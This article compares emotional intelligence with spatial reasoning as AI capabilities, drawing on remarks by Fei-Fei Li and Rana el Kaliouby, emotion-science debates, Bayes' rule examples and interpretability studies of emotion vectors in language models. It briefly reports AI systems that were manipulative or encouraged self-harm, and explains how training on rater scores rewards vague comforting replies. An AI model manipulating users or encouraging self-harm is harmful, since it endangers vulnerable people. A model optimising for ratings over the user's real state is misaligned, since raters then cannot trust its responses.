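# Emotional intelligence as an AI capability: how hard it is compared with spatial reasoning, and what would count as success

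## The claim and what it compares

Emotional intelligence is the ability to perceive, understand and respond well to emotions. Spatial intelligence is the ability to understand, reason about and act in three-dimensional space. In 2025 and 2026, several AI researchers and company founders named one or both as a major ability that AI still lacked. Some people draw from such remarks the stronger claim that emotional intelligence is as hard for AI as spatial intelligence.

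The remarks closest to that claim come from Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who led the making of ImageNet, the labelled collection of 15 million images on which neural networks made their breakthrough in 2012. In 2024 she co-founded World Labs, which builds AI with spatial intelligence. In June 2025 she was the guest on *Teaching AI to Understand the Physical World*, an episode of the technology podcast No Priors. The show notes include a segment called "Missing gaps in the AI future", and a published summary lists emotional intelligence and haptics, the sense of touch in robots, among future directions for AI. Neither compares the difficulty of emotional intelligence with that of spatial reasoning.

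Li went further that November, in the Lenny's Podcast episode *The Godmother of AI on jobs, robots*. When the host, Lenny Rachitsky, asked whether more data and computing power would be enough to advance AI, Li replied that the field needed new ideas as well. She said AI could not count the chairs in a video of a couple of office rooms, though a toddler could, or derive the laws of motion from the movements of the planets, as Isaac Newton did. Then she described a student who comes to a teacher's office to talk about motivation, what to study and whatever is bothering them. In such a conversation, Li said, "you don't get that level of emotional cognitive intelligence from today's AI."

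The claim that emotional intelligence is as hard as spatial intelligence is a fairly loose reading of remarks like Li's. She was listing gaps, and the items on her list differ so much in difficulty that their order can hardly be a ranking. Small children can count chairs, while Newton's feat happened once. The conversation in the teacher's office falls somewhere between, since many adults manage it and plenty do it badly. If anything, Li's writing suggests that spatial intelligence is harder. In her essay *From Words to Worlds: Spatial Intelligence is AI's Next Frontier*, she says of building spatially intelligent systems that "the scope of this challenge exceeds anything AI has faced before." That is also weak evidence for a ranking, because she does not mention emotion in the comparison and the essay introduces her company's work.

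### Others who call it a frontier

Rana el Kaliouby makes the most forceful case for emotional intelligence. She co-founded Affectiva, an MIT spin-off that used machine learning to read people's emotional states from nonverbal cues, and sold it in 2021. In a conversation at the 2026 South by Southwest festival, published as Masters of Scale's *Humanize AI before it dehumanizes us*, she called the "EQ" of machines the next frontier and said that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as capable as people across the board) would "absolutely need" emotional and social intelligence. She gave humanoid robots as an example. The leading ones can unload a dishwasher and fold laundry, she said, but she would not want any of them in her home because they are big and scary and do not know how to interact with people.

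Li has said something very similar about her own subject. At an event for start-up founders in June 2025, she said that AGI "will not be complete without spatial intelligence", according to the transcript in The Singju Post. Both statements are about what a complete AI would need. They don't imply that the two abilities are equally hard to build, because an ability can be necessary without being especially hard.

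Pareto AI's *Introducing AttuneBench* describes emotional intelligence as under-measured compared with coding, reasoning or maths, and adds that a coding error produces a bug, while an emotional misstep can hurt someone. Pareto AI developed its test of emotional skill in conversation with Thoughtful, which builds collaborative AI systems, according to AI Engineer's profile *Karina Nguyen*. Nguyen, who runs Thoughtful, previously worked on Claude at Anthropic and ChatGPT at OpenAI. *AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) presents the test as a remedy for the artificial set-ups of earlier ones. The open-source AI group LAION had already made a similar case when it released tools for recognizing emotion with Intel in June 2025. *DO THEY SEE WHAT WE SEE?* (Schuhmann, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues, 2025) called true emotional intelligence a critical dimension that AI had yet to realize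 fully.

The start-up Humans& is often mentioned in the same context, though its aim is broader. It raised $480 million in seed funding in January 2026, and Johnivan (2026), in *This $4.4B AI Startup, Backed by Jeff Bezos, Focuses on Human Workers*, described it as centering its technology on people while much of the industry tries to replace their labor. That view of what AI is for implies some skill with people, but it doesn't address how hard emotion is for AI.

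Li and El Kaliouby both have a financial interest in their fields. World Labs sells Marble, which generates three-dimensional worlds from a sentence or an image, and Li confirmed to Lenny's Podcast that the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz's firm is an investor. When World Labs bought the simulation start-up SceniX in July 2026, Li, Li and Casado (2026) discussed the purchase in *Fei-Fei Li on Spatial Intelligence and Robotics* on the investor's website, which called machine understanding of the physical world one of AI's biggest unsolved problems. El Kaliouby is a managing partner of Blue Tulip Ventures, which backs what she calls human-centric AI. A second interview with her, Masters of Scale's *ChatGPT doesn’t want you to email your ex*, has one segment on human-centric AI as "the investment thesis to watch" and another on human emotion as the next frontier. Founders and investors benefit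 when people think a problem is important, unsolved and close to a solution, so their use of the word "frontier" deserves some skepticism. Li gains little from her remarks about emotion, because World Labs does not sell emotional skill, but her expertise is in vision and robotics.

### The argument from missing data

The most developed argument comes from *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026), by the neuroscience and cognitive science researchers Mineault, Griffiths and Escola. They try to explain why AI is "jagged", meaning excellent at some hard tasks and poor at some easy ones. They asked three leading models of late 2025 to build a small web application for practicing chess endgames that a player can win in one move. The models wrote competent code for a board with draggable pieces, but most often filled it with invalid positions. A novice programmer might have struggled with the dragging but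 would have checked the positions. When the researchers pointed out the failures to one of the systems, it kept to its bad strategy, although it had already loaded a chess library that could have checked every position.

Mineault and colleagues' explanation is that AI learns mostly from the text, images and other things people produce, and has little access to the thoughts and feelings behind them. Some abilities rarely leave a clear trace because people use them privately, or once, or in conversations that never reach the internet. Mineault and colleagues call these abilities "cognitive dark matter" because people infer them from their effects. They list six kinds, including emotional intelligence, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), lifelong learning, and social and common-sense reasoning.

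They add that developers are not testing for emotional skill. They collected 37 benchmarks from the launch documents of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro and had a language model sort each one by the most advanced ability it probes, repeating the sorting 50 times to check whether it was stable. The sorting used another group's three tiers: abilities that AI has largely mastered, abilities with partial progress, and abilities that AI research has rarely explored. Almost every benchmark fell in the middle tier. The two clear exceptions, neither of which tests emotional skill, were a test of working out unfamiliar rules and a test of customer support, which calls for some reasoning about other minds.

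The same scheme has a bearing on the comparison with space. It places spatial representation and mapping under partial progress, and emotional intelligence, along with empathy, under "rarely explored". It would be easy to conclude that emotion is the harder of the two. But the tiers record how thoroughly researchers have explored an ability in AI systems, and an ability can sit in the bottom tier simply because few people have worked on it. (Tactile perception is there too.)

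This argument gives a plausible reason why emotional skill might lag. The survey supports the narrower point that the leading labs did not feature emotional skill when they launched their models in late 2025, but it does not show what they test in private. As evidence of actual failures, Mineault and colleagues cite AI systems that were tone-deaf or manipulative and, worse, some that encouraged self-harm. These cases are serious, but they do not give a failure rate, which is needed to compare AI with people. Novels, advice columns and support forums contain an enormous amount of writing about feelings, so the shortage may be slight for some parts of emotional skill and real for others, such as tone of voice or the course of a long private conversation.

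Their remedy is to train models on the process behind behavior as well as the behavior itself. The three kinds of data they want are hidden variables that researchers infer by fitting models of the mind to large behavioral studies, records of things like eye movements and people thinking aloud, and brain recordings taken alongside behavior. They suggest about 500 hours of good brain data as a first milestone, and say it is an open question whether the method works.

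### What the two abilities include

The psychologists John Mayer, Peter Salovey and David Caruso divide emotional intelligence into four branches, which Li's teacher can illustrate. The first is perceiving emotions, as when the teacher hears that the student's voice has gone flat. The second is using emotions to help thinking. When the teacher feels gloomy and critical, she proofreads and leaves planning next term for a better day. The third is understanding how emotions arise and change, for instance that disappointment over one failed exam can harden into dislike of the whole subject. The fourth is managing emotions in oneself and in others, as when the teacher lets the student calm down before they talk about what to do.

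The model describes people, and it fits an AI system unevenly. Perceiving and understanding emotions apply to both. For an AI system, managing emotions mostly means responding well to the user. Using emotions is an awkward fit because it assumes that the thinker has moods. The nearest counterpart is probably a system that considers the user's emotional state when deciding what to raise and when. AI researchers tend to use a shorter list of abilities. Lubrano and colleagues define emotional intelligence as perceiving, understanding and responding appropriately to others' emotional states. The post *Can Large Language Models reason about emotions like humans?* stays closer to the psychologists' definition, defining it as recognizing, understanding and managing emotions, including one's own.

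Within that shorter list, reading an emotion and responding well to it are different skills, and either can occur without the other. A swindler may read loneliness accurately and use it to empty someone's bank account, and a neighbor who mistakes grief for tiredness may still do the right thing by bringing dinner. Feeling an emotion is different from both skills. According to Shortform's 2026 summary of Li's August 2026 appearance on Huberman Lab, *Using AI to Increase Your Intelligence & Enrich Humanity*, she said that a machine can tell a patient "I'm sorry you're so sick" by following statistical patterns, without wanting the patient to get better. Her example of the conversation in the teacher's office concerns skill, which better engineering might supply. A higher score on a test of emotional skill would not supply the concern missing from the machine's words to the patient. Mineault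 and colleagues take a practical approach, in which one can assess how well machines pick up emotional cues and whether their responses help without settling whether they "feel".

Spatial intelligence is also broader than it first appears. Li's everyday examples are parking a car, catching a set of keys and pouring coffee without looking. She also cites the discovery of the structure of DNA, in which James Watson and Francis Crick worked out a three-dimensional double helix partly from a flat X-ray photograph by Rosalind Franklin. Her definition includes the ability to create worlds, which is what Marble does, so it is broader than the definition at the head of this section.

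Emotional intelligence and spatial reasoning each include many skills, so either can look harder depending on which skills are compared. For example, spatial reasoning looks easier if the tasks are counting chairs and comforting a bereaved person, but harder if they are controlling a household robot and naming the emotion in an obvious smile.

### Four senses of "hard"

"Hard" is as ambiguous as the names of the abilities. It can mean at least four things here, and an ability that is hard in one sense may be easy in another.

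Difficulty can mean how far AI falls short of people on the same task, as Li's chairs illustrate. This is the easiest sense to measure, but also the quickest to go out of date, since a single new model can close a gap. The gap also depends on which people AI is compared with. That hardly matters for the chairs, because nearly everyone gets the answer. For the talk in the office, a chatbot might match an average adult and fall well short of a gifted teacher.

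A problem can also be hard because the evidence fits more than one answer. In a photograph, a small chair close to the camera can look the same size as a large one farther away. A student who says "I'm fine" while staring at the floor may be ashamed, angry or just tired. Mathematicians and vision scientists call such problems ill-posed. To choose between the answers, a system needs prior knowledge of what is likely, or new evidence from moving the camera or asking the student, because it can't work out the answer by thinking longer about the same photograph or the same two words.

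Scarcity of training data is a more ordinary obstacle. Li describes it in robotics, where videos are plentiful but do not record the actions a robot must learn, and Mineault and colleagues make a similar argument about private conversations. Money can relieve a shortage of data in a way it cannot relieve ambiguity. A company can pay thousands of consenting people to wear sensors or record their conversations.

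The last sense is the difficulty of checking an answer. Every test needs a ground truth, the answer it treats as correct. For the chairs, someone can walk into the rooms and count. For the student's state of mind, the best available check is usually the student's own account, and students may not know what they feel or may not want to say. Whether the teacher responded well is even harder to check, since the effect may show only months later, if at all. The difficulty of checking also affects how systems are built. When a computer can check answers easily, developers can let a model practice millions of times and reward what works. Otherwise, they depend on other models or on human raters, who disagree with one another.

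A careful video of the rooms is usually enough to check a chair count. When models failed at this task in 2025, they were far behind people on a problem with a clear answer. In the teacher's office, by contrast, a chatbot could do as well as most teachers and nobody would have a good way to prove it.

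## Why feelings and three-dimensional scenes are both hard to infer

Counting chairs in a video and working out what is bothering a student are both ill-posed problems, and the same mathematics describes them. The two problems are fairly similar, but they differ in how anyone could find out the right answer.

### Recovering depth from a flat picture

The simplest camera is a dark box with a pinhole in the front. Light from each point of an object travels in a straight line through the hole to the back wall, where it forms an upside-down picture. Similar triangles give the size of that picture:

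image size = focal length × object size ÷ distance

The focal length of a pinhole camera is the depth of the box, say 50 millimeters. A chair 1 meter tall and 2 meters away makes an image 50 × 1 ÷ 2 = 25 millimeters tall. A chair 2 meters tall and 4 meters away makes an image 50 × 2 ÷ 4 = 25 millimeters tall, so the two look the same. A 10-centimeter toy chair 20 centimeters from the hole would look the same too. The image determines the ratio of a chair's size to its distance, but not the size or distance alone.

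People rarely notice the problem because they know that most chairs are about a meter tall. That knowledge is not in the image, and it fails for the giant chair outside a furniture shop. New evidence works better. If the photographer moves the camera 10 centimeters to the side and takes another picture, the image of a chair 2 meters away shifts by 50 × 0.1 ÷ 2 = 2.5 millimeters, while the image of a chair 4 meters away shifts by only 1.25. The shift gives the distance, and the distance gives the size. (The photographer has to know how far the camera moved. Otherwise the whole room might be twice as large and the step twice as long.)

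In her June 2025 talk, transcribed by The Singju Post, Li called this flattening "mathematically ill posed." Her host, Diana Hu of the start-up investor Y Combinator, had suggested that vision was in some ways harder than language, and Li agreed for several reasons. Language is one-dimensional, since syllables come one after another, whereas the world has three dimensions, or four with time, and so allows far more combinations. Eyes and cameras flatten the world to two dimensions, which she said is why animals have several senses. People make language up entirely, while a spatial system has to both generate worlds and reconstruct the real one. A video game can put a chair anywhere that physics allows, but a household robot needs to know where the chair is. There is also plenty of language on the internet, but most spatial knowledge is in people's heads.

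Li also argued from evolution, which took about 540 million years to develop vision and, by her estimate, less than half a million to develop human language. These timescales are a weak guide to how long engineers will take to build either ability.

The flattening is the only one of Li's reasons that makes the problem ill-posed. Extra dimensions make it bigger, and scarce data makes it harder to solve in practice. The data may not be that scarce, since Li wrote in the essay on her newsletter, drfeifei, that online images and videos are abundant and that the difficulty is extracting spatial information from them. Her comparison is again with language, but some of it also applies to emotion. A person's emotional signals are spread across face, voice and posture, and they unfold over time. To reply well to the student, the teacher has to reconstruct what the student actually feels and generate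 something to say.

### Inferring a feeling from a smile

The student's smile, silence or flat voice is a signal, and the emotion is its hidden cause. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, combines the signal with knowledge of the situation:

P(emotion | signal, context) ∝ P(signal | emotion, context) × P(emotion | context)

P stands for probability and the upright bar for "given". The listener wants to know the left side, which is how likely an emotion is given what the person shows and the situation they are in. On the right, P(signal | emotion, context) is the likelihood, or how often people who feel that emotion in that situation give that signal. P(emotion | context) is the prior, or how common the emotion is in that situation before the listener observes the signal. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the listener multiplies likelihood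 by prior for each possible emotion, then divides each product by the sum of all the products.

Suppose a guest at a party smiles and must be either amused or embarrassed. In this invented example, 60% of amused people and 40% of embarrassed people smile. Because the party is going well, the prior is 70% for amusement and 30% for embarrassment.

- Amused: 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42
- Embarrassed: 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.12
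- Chance of amusement: 0.42 ÷ (0.42 + 0.12) = 78%

Now suppose the guest has just spilled a drink on the host, which changes the prior to 20% for amusement and 80% for embarrassment.

- Amused: 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.12
- Embarrassed: 0.40 × 0.80 = 0.32
- Chance of amusement: 0.12 ÷ (0.12 + 0.32) = 27%

The smile raised the chance of amusement from 70% to 78% in one case and from 20% to 27% in the other. The spilled drink mattered far more. A system that sees only a cropped face can't see the drink, however good its vision is.

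The example uses the same likelihoods, 60% and 40%, in both situations, but the formula allows them to differ. An embarrassed guest may smile more in front of the host than alone in the kitchen. How much the likelihoods depend on the situation is close to the central question in a long dispute in psychology.

The same rule applies to the photograph of the chair. A 1-meter chair at 2 meters and a 2-meter chair at 4 meters are both certain to produce a 25-millimeter image, so which one is more probable depends only on the prior. For a camera, the likelihoods can be calculated exactly from optics for every object. But no known law predicts a person's facial expression from their embarrassment, so researchers have to estimate those likelihoods by observing people who are feeling something.

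### How often faces match feelings

The best-known attempt to collect those estimates is *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, Adolphs and three other researchers from psychology, neuroscience and computing. The work took two years and covered more than 1,000 studies, according to an article in The Verge that the Association for Psychological Science excerpted. The researchers tested what they call the common view, that anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise each have a facial configuration that reveals the emotion.

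For that to hold, people would have to make the face most times they feel the emotion, which Barrett and colleagues call reliability, and rarely make it otherwise, which they call specificity. On reliability, they cite a meta-analysis that pooled 76 studies with 4,487 participants. The expected face appeared in 22% of emotional episodes on average, ranging from 11% to 35% depending on the emotion. The correlation between the strength of the emotion and the strength of the expression averaged .31, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Faces matched feelings more often than expected by chance, but most of the time they did not match.

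Anger is the clearest case. Barrett told The Verge that people scowl less than 30% of the time when they are angry and often scowl when they are not, for example when they are concentrating. The 30% figure alone is not enough to infer anger from a scowl. One also needs to know how often people scowl when they are not angry, which most studies do not report. Suppose that people scowl in 30% of angry moments and 10% of other moments, and that they are angry 5% of the time. (Only the 30% is based on data.) A scowl would then nearly triple the probability of anger, but only to about 14%, so a system that labeled every scowl as anger would be wrong about 86% of the time.

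Smiles pose a similar problem. Psychologists long took the Duchenne smile, which raises the cheeks and wrinkles the corners of the eyes, as a mark of real happiness. Barrett and colleagues describe two field studies of judo fighters who had just won their matches. In one, only 8 of 55 winners produced a Duchenne smile, all of them while interacting with someone. In the other, 25 of 119 did. Facing an audience predicted the smile better than the fighter's reported happiness did.

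### Basic and constructed emotions

These numbers matter to two rival theories. One is basic emotion theory, developed mainly by Paul Ekman, which holds that a small set of emotions evolved in all humans and that each has a characteristic expression. His most famous evidence comes from Papua New Guinea. *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* recounts how Ekman asked members of a preliterate group there to show how they would look if, for example, their child had died. Americans recognized their expressions with high accuracy, and the group reliably recognized expressions that Americans had posed.

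Barrett's theory of constructed emotion holds that "anger" names a varied family of episodes, which the brain assembles from bodily sensations, the situation and learned concepts. If so, there is no reason to expect them to share one facial expression. An angry person might scowl, laugh or go still, depending on what would help at the time.

Much of the argument is about method. *Basic Emotions or Constructed Emotions* notes that the evidence for universal expressions rests mostly on posed or acted faces. *Faking It Isn’t Making It* (Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo, 2025) explains that if the person in the photograph felt nothing in particular, an experiment can show that viewers agree about the face but not that they are right about the feeling. Westerners choose the expected word about 85% of the time when they pick from a list, Barrett writes, but American participants name the expected emotion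 less than half the time without a list. Outside Western cultures, the expected readings can disappear. Trobriand Islanders, who live in Papua New Guinea, interpret the wide-eyed, gasping face that Westerners associate with fear as a threat.

Defenders of basic emotion theory have a serious reply based on their opponents' own data. *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021) reported an average co-occurrence effect of .13 for complete expressions and .23 with partial ones included, and a correlation of .30 between the intensity of the emotion and that of the facial expression. It concluded that the six emotions do not reliably co-occur with their predicted signals. *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023) argued that the same results show the opposite, because the effects were up to 1.5 times the average effect in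 social psychology and larger than 76% of the pooled effects reported across personality and social psychology. It added that the original analysis had left out some relevant studies, including ones that followed the same person through different emotions, and that including them would probably increase the effects.

Both sides have a point because they are answering different questions. A correlation of .30 is a respectable finding about people in general, but it means that the strength of a feeling accounts for about 9% of the variation in facial expression (.30 squared). That is very little to go on when reading one person on one occasion, which is the harder task an AI system faces when talking to a user. The omitted within-person studies could matter, since a system that knows how a particular user normally looks has a better baseline than one comparing strangers.

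The theories have also moved closer together than the tone of the debate suggests. *Debate*, by Keltner, Cordaro and colleagues, defends basic emotion theory but accepts that some emotions have no distinct facial expression, and also counts voice, gaze, head movement, posture and touch as signals. *The expression of awe* (Keltner and Monroy, 2026) describes awe as a coordinated pattern of mouth and gaze activity, short vocal sounds and an upturned head, with "some degree of universality". The blog post *Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions* concludes that each side was right to reject the view it attributed to the other, and that they disagreed directly much less than they seemed to think.

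Researchers still disagree about where the variation comes from. On the basic view, there is a core signal that people modify to suit their culture, hide on purpose or express with a local accent. An AI system could in principle learn to correct for these changes and recover the signal. On the constructed view, there is no core signal, so the system has to learn what a given face means for a particular person in a particular situation. In terms of Bayes' rule, the likelihoods then depend almost entirely on context.

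### Evidence since 2019

Newer studies use more natural data but have not settled the dispute. *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (Bownds, 2020) reproduces the abstract of a Nature study by Alan Cowen and colleagues, which applied machine learning to real-world behavior to link expressions with social situations. The finding that expressions occur in similar contexts across the world gives some support to the basic view, but a link between faces and situations does not show what people felt.

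In *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024) showed people 2,185 short videos of things like births, funerals and practical jokes, filmed 45,231 of their reactions and asked them what they felt. They then used the filmed reactions to predict the average feeling that each video evoked. Predictions from a single reaction correlated .26 with that average in the United States and .14 in Japan. Averaging many people's expressions raised the correlations to .70 and .80.

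That jump is the most useful result in the newer literature, but it's easy to misread. Averaging faces cancels out individual quirks, so it recovers the emotional effect of the video rather than the state of any one viewer. That could help a film studio test a trailer, but not a chatbot that has only one user's face to go on. The instructions also asked participants to use their faces expressively, which probably made the faces more informative than they are in ordinary life, and the Japanese figures come from only 61 people. Cowen and several of his co-authors work at Hume AI, a company that builds emotion-reading technology, though the low single-face figures don't make that technology look good.

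Other studies suggest that some feelings show on the face more than others. In *Divergence between facial expressions and self-reported emotions*, people's ratings of their own joy correlated strongly with automated scores of their facial expressions, but their ratings of sadness did not correlate at all. The researchers suspect that passively watching sad videos was too mild to move the face much. *Emotional contagion in dyadic online video conferences* studied people talking to one another. Speakers reported the most anger in the conversations meant to bring out anger, yet their faces showed no more anger there than in the joyful or sad ones, and about as much joy as in the joyful ones. Polite smiling would explain this, and a system watching the video might have mistaken an angry conversation for a pleasant one.

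In *More than just smiling* (September 2026), Manokara, Teulings and colleagues tested whether positive emotions have specific facial expressions. They asked 163 Dutch speakers to sit alone in front of a camera and tell true stories about 22 positive emotions, and corrected for facial movements that are common whatever the emotion. Nine emotions had their own pattern, such as raised cheeks and closed eyes for sexual desire. Eight shared a pattern in pairs, so that raised eyebrows went with both hope and inspiration. Five, including admiration, had no specific facial action. The expressions were more specific than skeptics might have expected, but participants chose the few seconds of film in which they thought they had shown each emotion most strongly, which a listener cannot do.

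*From seeing to showing* (Lee, Hwang and Kim, 2026), another review from that month, still calls it "highly contested" whether faces reliably mirror emotions. It says that basic emotion theory would be supported if particular feelings produced the same brain activity and the same facial movements across many situations. The constructed view would be supported, according to the review, if the brain activity behind an expression changed with people's goals and circumstances while they reported the same feeling.

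### Checking the answer

Anyone can check a vision system's output by measuring the chair, but no instrument measures the student's feeling in the same way. Barrett and colleagues found no objective measure, or combination of measures, that reliably and uniquely identifies one emotion. The skin's electrical conductance, which increases with sweating, can rise, fall or stay the same during anger. Brain-imaging studies report distinct patterns for different emotions, but the patterns vary between studies.

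A better scanner would not obviously fix this. To show that a scanner detects anger, researchers need people they already know to be angry, and they know this only from what those people say or from the judgment of observers or the researchers themselves. The scanner can then be no more trustworthy than those reports and judgments. Length measurement also had to begin without an independent standard, but two rulers held against the same chair agree, and no measure of emotion agrees with others nearly as closely.

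That leaves the person's own account, but some people have an emotion without being aware of it, and some have great difficulty putting feelings into words, a condition called alexithymia. In *The Emotion Labeling Problem in Affective Computing Research*, Montag, Xu and colleagues (2025) propose that the people in a video should label their own emotions for AI training, but concede that this fails when someone has poor insight into what they feel.

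People also hide their feelings, a problem that objects in a scene don't pose. Montag and colleagues give the example of someone in deep mourning who puts on a happy face. The skill develops early. In experiments by the psychologist Pamela Cole, preschool children unwrapped a disappointing present, such as a pair of broken sunglasses. They smiled and thanked the adult who had given it to them, but they also tended to look down, slump their shoulders and say negative things about the gift. A system that observed more than their mouths might therefore have detected their disappointment, though adults are presumably better at hiding theirs.

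A question about what someone feels may not always have a single right answer, whereas a chair has one height whether or not anyone measures it. If the constructed view of emotion is right, what a person feels depends partly on the concepts they use to make sense of it, so two people with the same racing heart might be in different emotional states. Asking people what they feel can also change the answer, since someone who is repeatedly asked "are you angry?" may become angry. On the basic view of emotion, there is more of a fact to discover, but people can still feel several emotions at once.

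### What each field can train on

Text about feelings and images of places are both abundant online, but each supplies only part of what a system needs. Stories and forum posts describe many situations and the emotions they led to, so a model that learns from them should have good priors, such as how people feel after spilling a drink on their host. They are much less useful for learning likelihoods, meaning how probable a given facial expression or tone of voice is for each feeling. Images have the opposite gap, because they contain a huge number of signals but rarely come with the distances, sizes and forces behind them.

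Engineers can fill that gap with depth sensors, which record distances alongside the picture, and with simulators, which can render millions of rooms and record the position of every chair. Li's essay lists synthetic data and depth among the useful supplements. Simulation helps less with emotion. A computer can render a scowling face as easily as a chair, but whoever labels the face "angry" has assumed the link between scowls and anger that the system was supposed to learn.

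Real recordings paired with reports of feeling are slow to collect. Manokara and colleagues paid each participant €40 for a session of about two and a half hours and collected 3,541 clips. A certified expert took about 200 hours to code the facial movements in just 264 of them by hand. Cowen and colleagues describe their 45,231 reactions as orders of magnitude larger than earlier published databases of the kind, but ImageNet had 15 million labelled pictures. *A Review of 25 Spontaneous and Dynamic Facial Expression Databases* (Kim, Bian and Krumhuber, 2025) shows that unposed material exists, but notes that most earlier research used posed, static faces. Data for text-based emotional skill is probably easier to get than data for robotics, but data for reading faces and voices is probably harder to get, at least until a company collects reports of feeling from millions of consenting users.

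### Harder, easier or not comparable

Emotion seems harder to infer accurately than spatial layout because a person's feelings can remain ambiguous after every reasonable effort to learn them, including asking. But this ambiguity limits people too, so it does not follow that AI will struggle to match them. Nearly everyone can count the chairs in a room, whereas people read strangers' faces much less reliably, which makes their performance easier to match. Emotion could easily be the harder problem if AI is judged against the truth but the easier one if it is judged against an average person.

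One argument that emotion is easier to infer is that there is abundant text about it and people can be asked about their feelings in words, which language models handle well. A robot can't learn an object's distance by asking. Errors about emotion are also easier to tolerate. A robot that misjudges the distance to a mug by three centimeters knocks it over, while a teacher who can't tell whether a student is ashamed or tired can say "you seem quieter than usual", which suits both. But a robot can look again, or touch the mug and adjust, without having to deal with deliberate deception. Asking people works badly in the cases that matter most, when they are hiding distress. The argument is strong for a patient text conversation with a willing person and weak for a system that has to judge silently from a camera, such as one that watches a driver for signs of rage.

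Inferring feelings and inferring three-dimensional scenes can be compared in one respect at a time, even though spatial error is measured in centimeters and emotional error has no unit. Inferring feelings seems harder in that it leaves more doubt, while inferring scenes seems harder in that ordinary tasks demand more precision.

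## How a model arrives at a reading of someone's emotion

A text-only chatbot cannot see a user's face or hear their voice, so it infers emotion from the user's words, the earlier conversation, and what it learned in training about how people tend to feel in various situations. In terms of Bayes' rule, its reading depends mostly on its priors, and the wording of the message is the only new evidence.

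### From message to reply

Suppose someone writes, "My boss gave my project to Dan. It's fine. Can you help me write him a handover note?" The model splits the message into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a long list of numbers. Many layers of calculation then update these lists, and each token's numbers can draw on those of the tokens before it. By the later layers, the numbers for "fine" can reflect the lost project as well as the word's dictionary meaning. From the final token's list, the model calculates a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the reply is complete.

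The model never has to state what the user feels. If it has a reading at all, it is a pattern in the numbers the model computes, which makes some replies more likely than others, such as one that mentions the boss before getting to the note.

A model learns the links between situations, words and feelings mostly during pretraining, when it is trained to predict the next token across an enormous amount of human writing. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026), Anthropic's study of its own model Claude Sonnet 4.5, explains why predicting text would teach a model about emotion. A frustrated customer writes differently from a satisfied one, and a desperate character in a story makes different choices from a calm one, so a model that keeps track of emotions predicts the text better.

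Developers then train the model to act as a helpful assistant. In one common method, people compare pairs of replies, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. The survey *Artificial Emotion* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model trained this way learns which comforting phrases get high ratings, but not whether they helped anyone.

Training on raters' scores can produce a fluent reply without an accurate reading. Suppose someone who lost a project is equally likely to be angry, ashamed or relieved. Raters give a reply that addresses anger 5 points if the person is angry and 1 point otherwise, so it averages (5 + 1 + 1) ÷ 3 = 2.3. They give "That sounds like a lot to deal with" 3 points whatever the person feels. Training therefore favors the vague reply, which a model can write without distinguishing anger from relief. The vague reply is a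 sensible opening, but a question might be better, and raters who see only one exchange can't see what the person's answer would have let the model say next.

### Locating emotion concepts

Sofroniew and colleagues looked for the reading in the numbers themselves. They listed 171 emotion words and had Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about a character who felt each one, with 12 stories on each of 100 topics. Their instructions banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the feeling through things like actions, dialogue and bodily sensations. The researchers then ran the stories through the model and recorded its activations, the lists of numbers at a given layer, from the 50th token onward. For each emotion they calculated:

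emotion vector = average activation on stories about that emotion − average activation across all the emotions

They also removed patterns that were common in emotionally neutral text. The resulting vector is a direction in the model's activation space, and a new text scores high on fear if its activations point in the fear direction.

The scores depend on meaning as well as on emotional words. In one test, a user says they feel great after taking Tylenol for pain and asks for help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 milligrams to a life-threatening 8,000, the "terrified" score rose in the later layers, although the user was just as cheerful. The early layers showed no clear difference, which suggests that the model combined the dose with the rest of the message between the early and later layers.

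Psychologists often place emotions on two scales, valence (how pleasant the emotion is) and arousal (how activated the person is). The vectors are arranged similarly. Their main axis of variation correlated .81 with people's ratings of valence, and the next correlated .66 with arousal. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this especially surprising, since much simpler analyses of words might show the same. Similar patterns appear in models other than Claude. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) recovered the valence axis in two open models, with correlations of up to .76 and .83, and Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, found a similar emotional structure across texts as different as English tweets, Hindi short stories and old German plays.

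*Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on how a model gets from a situation to an emotion. It draws on appraisal theory, which holds that emotions arise from how people evaluate a situation, for instance whether it is pleasant and who caused it. The data were 6,800 short accounts of events whose writers had reported their own emotion and rated the event on 23 such appraisals. In Llama 3.2 1B, a small model with 16 layers, the information about emotion was largely in place by the tenth layer. Copying middle-layer activations from one account into the model's processing of another often transferred the first account's emotion label to the second.

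Tak and colleagues then altered the appraisals. When they strengthened the direction for "someone else caused this", the model answered "anger" more often, and when they weakened it, the model answered "guilt" more often. So something like an evaluation of the situation seems to contribute to the answer. But they analyzed only the accounts on which the model agreed with the writer, so the work explains right answers better than wrong ones. They also ran the appraisal experiments only on that one small model.

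A model can also contain information that it barely uses. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) found eight emotion directions in two small Qwen models. A simple classifier that used only a tweet's scores on those directions could tell positive tweets from negative ones with 89% accuracy for the smaller model and 91% for the larger. But when the researchers deleted the directions from the models' activations, accuracy fell by only 2.4 and 1.1 percentage points more than when they deleted random directions that disturbed the activations by the same amount. On film reviews, the extra loss was about 0.6 points and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Sorting text into positive and negative is much cruder than reading an emotion, but the result is a good reason to be cautious about any claim that a model "understands"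 sadness because researchers found a sadness vector in it.

### Reading the user and shaping the reply

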